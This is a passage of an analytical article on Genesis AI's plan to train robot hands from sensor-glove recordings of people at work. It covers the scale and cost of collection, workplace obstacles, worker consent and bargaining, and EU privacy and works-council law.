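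That conversion is easier when the robot hand is close to human size. The hand that Yin and colleagues used is about as big as a person's, so they could use human fingertip positions as targets without rescaling them. It wiped a whiteboard with only six degrees of freedom, so for that task size mattered more than having all the joints of a human hand. Tasks such as turning a knife within the hand need more independent finger movements, which gives a hand with 20 degrees of freedom an advantage regardless of the training data.

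Genesis AI's approach has one clear advantage over a matched exoskeleton, which has to be redesigned for each robot hand and fits a limited range of people. Xu and colleagues suggest first designing a device that people can wear comfortably and then basing the robot hand on it. Genesis AI's plan is similar but starts from the human hand itself. Zheng and colleagues expect more human-like robot hands to improve transfer, and perhaps to allow robots to do new tasks without further training, but they did not measure either effect.

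Even a well-matched hand may not be able to copy recorded angles exactly. Both robot hands in the exoskeleton study had friction and loose gears, so the same motor command put a fingertip in different places depending on which way it had been moving. The robots usually did better when the model predicted changes in finger position instead of exact positions. A finger could then keep closing until it met the object, even if its starting position was slightly wrong. Without touch sensing, this raised success at turning a stove knob from 60% to 95%. Genesis Hand 1.0 has no gears in its fingers, which should reduce the problem. But if the company sends the glove's recorded angles straight to the joints, it will rely on exact positioning, which usually worked less well in these experiments.

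## Can collection grow by having people wear gloves at work?

Other groups' results give Genesis AI good reason to collect more recordings of people. The company plans to do this by supplying gloves to businesses, whose employees would produce training data by, in the words of its press release, "simply wearing the glove while working as usual". As of November 2026, no public evidence showed this happening on a large scale. People who record tasks for a living did most of the glove wearing that the company and journalists had described.

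### The case for recording ordinary work

A company can teach a hired collector to crack eggs in an afternoon, but it can't teach jet engine repair that quickly, the example Sun gave TechRadar. For a skill like that, even a few people wearing gloves at work could record a useful amount of data. If 100 mechanics each fit a particular part once a month, their gloves would record 200 examples in two months. The recordings would also include seized bolts and worn threads that nobody would think to stage.

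However, the robot would still need some robot data. If engine repair needed up to an hour of it, like most of the hard skills in the May videos, someone would have to collect that data on an engine. Workplace recordings therefore reduce the need to stage difficult tasks, but some staging will be necessary until the robot can do such tasks zero-shot.

Recordings of ordinary work are less useful when the work is repetitive. A packer who seals a box every 20 seconds does so 1,080 times in six recorded hours, and the second day's recording adds little to the first. On a collection floor, a manager can switch the worker to another task. The company also wants to start by selling robots for repetitive work, and Gervet named warehouses and manufacturing logistics in Fox News' *New AI brain lets robots move like humans*. Recordings from a customer's warehouse could help a robot that will work there,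 even if they do little to improve the general model.

### Who was wearing the gloves in 2026?

TechCrunch reported on 17 November that, according to Dina, more than 100 workers around the world wear the gloves and headset cameras. These workers could be employees doing their usual jobs or people paid to make recordings. Genesis AI's job advertisements suggest that most are paid to make recordings.

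Genesis AI's June advertisement for a *Data Operations Manager* describes operators who work at stations under shift leaders. The manager would expand the work "from a single floor into a global, multi-shift operation". Another advertisement, for a *Senior Data Collection Operator*, is for a job wearing the gloves and cameras and working out how to record well. In May, TechRadar similarly described "trainers" who wear the gloves and repeat a task, such as making an egg, hundreds of times.

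Recording at partners' sites was only beginning in June. The manager's duties included "mock-runs and first deployments that bring partner operators onto our gear". These operators could be a partner's regular staff or people it assigns to record. Partner sites have to follow the same playbook and meet the same metrics as the company's own floors, so people there have less room to work as they usually would. Some of the 100 wearers in November may well have been employees doing their own jobs, but Genesis AI hasn't published how many.

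The company has not given up teleoperation either. Genesis AI's *Robot Teleoperation Specialist* (2026), a September job advertisement, offers contract work in London, one or two days a week, steering robots through predefined tasks.

### How many wearers would the targets require?

In its June talk, Genesis AI spoke of scaling its data to "tens of millions of hours" but gave no date. Particle.news' *Genesis AI Unveils Eno, Wheeled General‑Purpose Robot* (2026) reported that the company planned to manufacture thousands of gloves later that year. In August, Gervet argued for human data by comparing the internet's role for language models to "hundreds of millions of hours" of human manipulation in hundreds of thousands of environments, according to Journal du Net's *Théophile Gervet (Genesis AI) : "Il fallait construire notre propre robot"* (2026). He did not present that figure as a collection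 target.

On 17 November, Genesis AI announced a $500 million funding round at a valuation of $3.5 billion, led by Khosla Ventures, Premji Invest and Eclipse. Sina Finance's *Genesis AI的CEO：我不明白机器人为什么需要头* (2026) lists data collection among the uses Zhou named for the money, along with AI training and building more Eno robots. The company hasn't disclosed how it will divide the funds.

Ten million hours a year would put "tens of millions" within reach in a few years. If each wearer provides *h* usable hours a day on *d* days a year, collecting *H* hours a year takes

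$$W = \frac{H}{h\,d}$$

wearers. The table assumes 250 working days.

| Usable hours per wearer per day | Wearers for 10 million hours a year | Time 100 wearers would need |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6,667 | 67 years |
| 3 | 13,333 | 133 years |
| 1 | 40,000 | 400 years |

Six hours is optimistic for an ordinary job. If people wear the glove for 90% of an eight-hour shift, use their hands for something worth recording 60% of that time, and 70% of the recordings pass the quality checks, each shift yields about three hours. The June advertisement also distinguishes collected hours from "accepted" ones, and the manager's duties include reporting what the company collected, its quality and its cost. Genesis AI therefore probably has the figures outsiders would need for this calculation.

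At six hours a day, 100 wearers would produce 150,000 hours a year, less than the total of over 200,000 hours of human data that the company reported in May. Reaching ten million hours in a year would take 67 times as many people. With one wearer each, 2,500 pairs of gloves would yield 3.75 million hours a year, and sharing each pair between two shifts could double that.

At about $300 a pair, 6,667 pairs of gloves would cost $2 million. But paying hired collectors $25 an hour for ten million hours would cost $250 million a year, half of the November round. Avoiding those wages is the best financial argument for recording people whom another employer already pays. Even if the glove slowed those employees by 5%, the lost work would be worth only $1.25 an hour, or $12.5 million a year.

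Other companies' figures suggest that collection on this scale is possible. The data supplier Human Archive claims it can collect up to 8,000 hours a day in homes, restaurants, construction and other settings, and one of its two datasets includes touch-sensing gloves. At that rate, it would collect two million hours in 250 days. It also plans to expand to more than 50,000 contributors, who would record ten million hours a year if each recorded 200. Sunday Robotics, a competitor that makes a wheeled household robot, has had people wear its sensor gloves in more than 500 homes, according to The Next Web. This is evidence that sensor gloves can work outside a company's own premises, though the number of wearers may differ from the number of homes.

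A staffing company may offer a compromise between hired collectors and regular employees. Business Insider's *First Look at Instawork’s Robot-Training Camera System for Gig Workers* (2026) describes a system that people wear while working real shifts in places such as commercial kitchens and grocery stores. It has five cameras and a computer in a backpack, and can record for eight hours. If workers accept that much equipment, they may also accept a thin pair of gloves. However, the system was only just launching, and it has no touch sensors on the fingers.

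### What makes a workplace harder than a collection floor?

Even a comfortable glove slows people down somewhat because it adds material at the fingertips. The camera may also change how they work. A mechanic who usually skips a step in the manual might follow it while being filmed. The recording would then show the official procedure, which is safer to teach a robot, but not the shortcuts that make an experienced mechanic quick.

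Hygiene rules make it harder to wear the sensor gloves for cooking and laboratory work, two of the company's main demonstrations. After touching raw egg, a cook has to wash or change gloves before touching a tomato. A $300 pair is too expensive to throw away several times an hour, so the cook would have to wash the sensor gloves or wear disposable gloves over them. An extra layer reduces the wearer's sense of touch and changes the friction and pressure that the sensors are supposed to record. Laboratory workers have the same difficulty with chemicals and infectious samples.

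Many workshops ban gloves around drills and lathes because the spinning parts can catch the fabric and pull the hand in. Other jobs require gloves that resist cuts or insulate against electricity, so a sensor glove would have to pass the same safety tests or fit under the protective glove. Many of these workplaces also contain a lot of metal, which can interfere with magnetic tracking.

Calibration time adds up across thousands of wearers. If each wearer spends five minutes calibrating their gloves at the start of a shift and after each of two breaks, 6,667 wearers would spend about 417,000 hours a year on it, which would cost over $10 million at $25 an hour. Slipped sensors are another problem. An experienced operator on a collection floor can spot one, but a cook during the lunch rush probably won't, and the company might discover the problem only after receiving the recording.

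The glove's size could also limit who can wear it. According to the June advertisement, it has "the exact geometry of our robot hand". If that means the glove comes in only one size, an employer would have to leave staff whose hands don't fit out of the collection, whereas a company hiring collectors can choose people whose hands do.

Recordings of ordinary work are also harder to label. At a station, the operator knows the task in advance, so the software can attach "crack the egg" to every attempt. During a real shift, a cook might start an omelette, answer a question and then clean a pan. A person or an AI model has to find where each task begins and ends and decide whether it succeeded. If a person needed ten minutes to label each hour, labeling ten million hours would take about 1,100 people a year, working 1,500 hours each. AI models that understand video can do much of this work, but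 people would still have to check a sample.

### Would workers and employers agree?

A warehouse employee who wears the glove may be helping to train a robot for the same warehouse. According to i-SCOOP, TechCrunch raised this concern in May, noting that workers may not be eager to wear gloves and cameras for this purpose. The plan will depend on incentives, consent and how companies treat the people who supply the data, i-SCOOP adds.

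On the broader worry about jobs, Gervet told Fox News that robots could fill "critical labor gaps" and give people time for more creative work, and that "Humans will still lead". In Money Today, he said he hoped robots would benefit workers as well as companies. If an employer can't fill its vacancies, a robot needn't displace anyone. But Genesis AI hasn't promised to send robots only to such employers, and a general hope about society doesn't protect individual wearers. The company's press release and its executives' interviews with TechRadar, Fox News and Money Today don't discuss what wearers would earn, whether they could refuse, or who would own the recordings.

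A worker who refused alone would also achieve little. A person who records 1,500 hours supplies 0.015% of a ten-million-hour collection, so the robot would learn the job almost as well without them. The worker who refused would lose any bonus and still face the same competition from the robot. Workers have much more influence if they negotiate as a group, particularly in specialised trades where the company can't easily find other people to record.

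If a hired collector costs $25 an hour, Genesis AI could offer employees an extra $5 an hour to wear the gloves and still save 80% on wages. An employee who recorded 1,500 hours a year would earn an extra $7,500, and ten million hours would cost $50 million. Workers might reasonably want more than extra pay, because the model can keep using their skills after they leave. They could ask for a share of the robot's revenue, retraining or a guarantee of employment. A revenue share would be hard to calculate because it is difficult to determine how much one person's recordings contributed to the model.

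Employers have reasons to hesitate too. An engine repair company's methods are part of what it sells. If its mechanics help train a general model, a competitor could later rent a robot that has learned from them. The employer might want to keep its recordings out of the shared model, but Genesis AI wants them for training that model. Cheaper or earlier access to robots could persuade some companies. Genesis AI already has a partnership with the Korean technology company LG CNS to test Eno in manufacturing and logistics, but the published descriptions are about robots at work, not employees wearing gloves.

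### Filming and measuring employees in the EU

Zhou plans to focus on American customers before expanding more widely in Europe, according to Sina Finance. European law still matters to the company, which was in advanced talks with potential customers in France, Germany and Italy in May, according to a Reuters article in Dawn. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also covers data that an organisation handles as part of the activities of an EU office, wherever the people in the data live. The GDPR could therefore apply even to recordings from Asia or California if the Paris office works with them.

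Head-camera video is personal data if someone can identify a person in it, including a colleague or customer who never agreed to take part. Glove recordings are personal data too if the company can link them to the wearer. They could reveal a tremor or an injured finger, and the GDPR has stricter rules for health data.

The company and the employer need a legal basis for recording. Consent is one option, but it is valid only if people give it freely. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers consent a problematic basis for most data processing at work, because employees may fear the consequences of saying no. An employer would have to let them refuse, or stop later, without losing shifts or standing. A large bonus would make this harder, since those who refuse would earn noticeably less than their colleagues.

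The other plausible basis is "legitimate interests". The company would have to show that it needs the recordings for a lawful purpose and that this need outweighs the workers' interests and rights. Genesis AI's argument that nobody can stage engine repair would help show that need, but it would be much weaker for packing boxes, which hired collectors could do in a studio. Workers could object to the recording, and the company would then need compelling reasons to continue.

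Whichever basis they use, the company and the employer have to explain what they record, why, who receives it and how long they keep it. They may not collect more than they need, so the camera should be off during breaks, and software should blur faces where possible. Large-scale recording of employees would very probably also require a written risk assessment beforehand. Sending the recordings from Europe to California requires a legal safeguard, such as a contract with standard terms that the European Commission has approved.

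Who owns a recording depends mainly on contracts rather than the GDPR. The GDPR does give workers a right to a copy of their personal data and, in some circumstances, to have it erased. Deleting a file is easy, but removing what a trained model learned from it may require retraining. Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use of a recording unlawful, so the company should explain before a worker's first shift what will happen to models already trained on the recordings if the worker later withdraws.

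Employers might also want to use the recordings to judge their workers. The glove registers every pause and dropped part, so a manager could compare workers in great detail. Under the GDPR, an employer can't freely judge performance with data collected for robot training. The simplest safeguard would be for Genesis AI to receive the recordings directly and never give the employer any that identify individuals.

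National laws also give workers a collective say. In Germany, an elected works council has to agree before an employer introduces equipment that can monitor behaviour or performance. Italian employers generally need an agreement with workplace unions or permission from the labour inspectorate to use equipment that allows remote monitoring. French employers must inform employees and, in larger companies, consult their elected representatives. A German works council could refuse to approve the gloves until the employer rules out performance monitoring, and could use the same negotiations to seek guarantees about pay and jobs.
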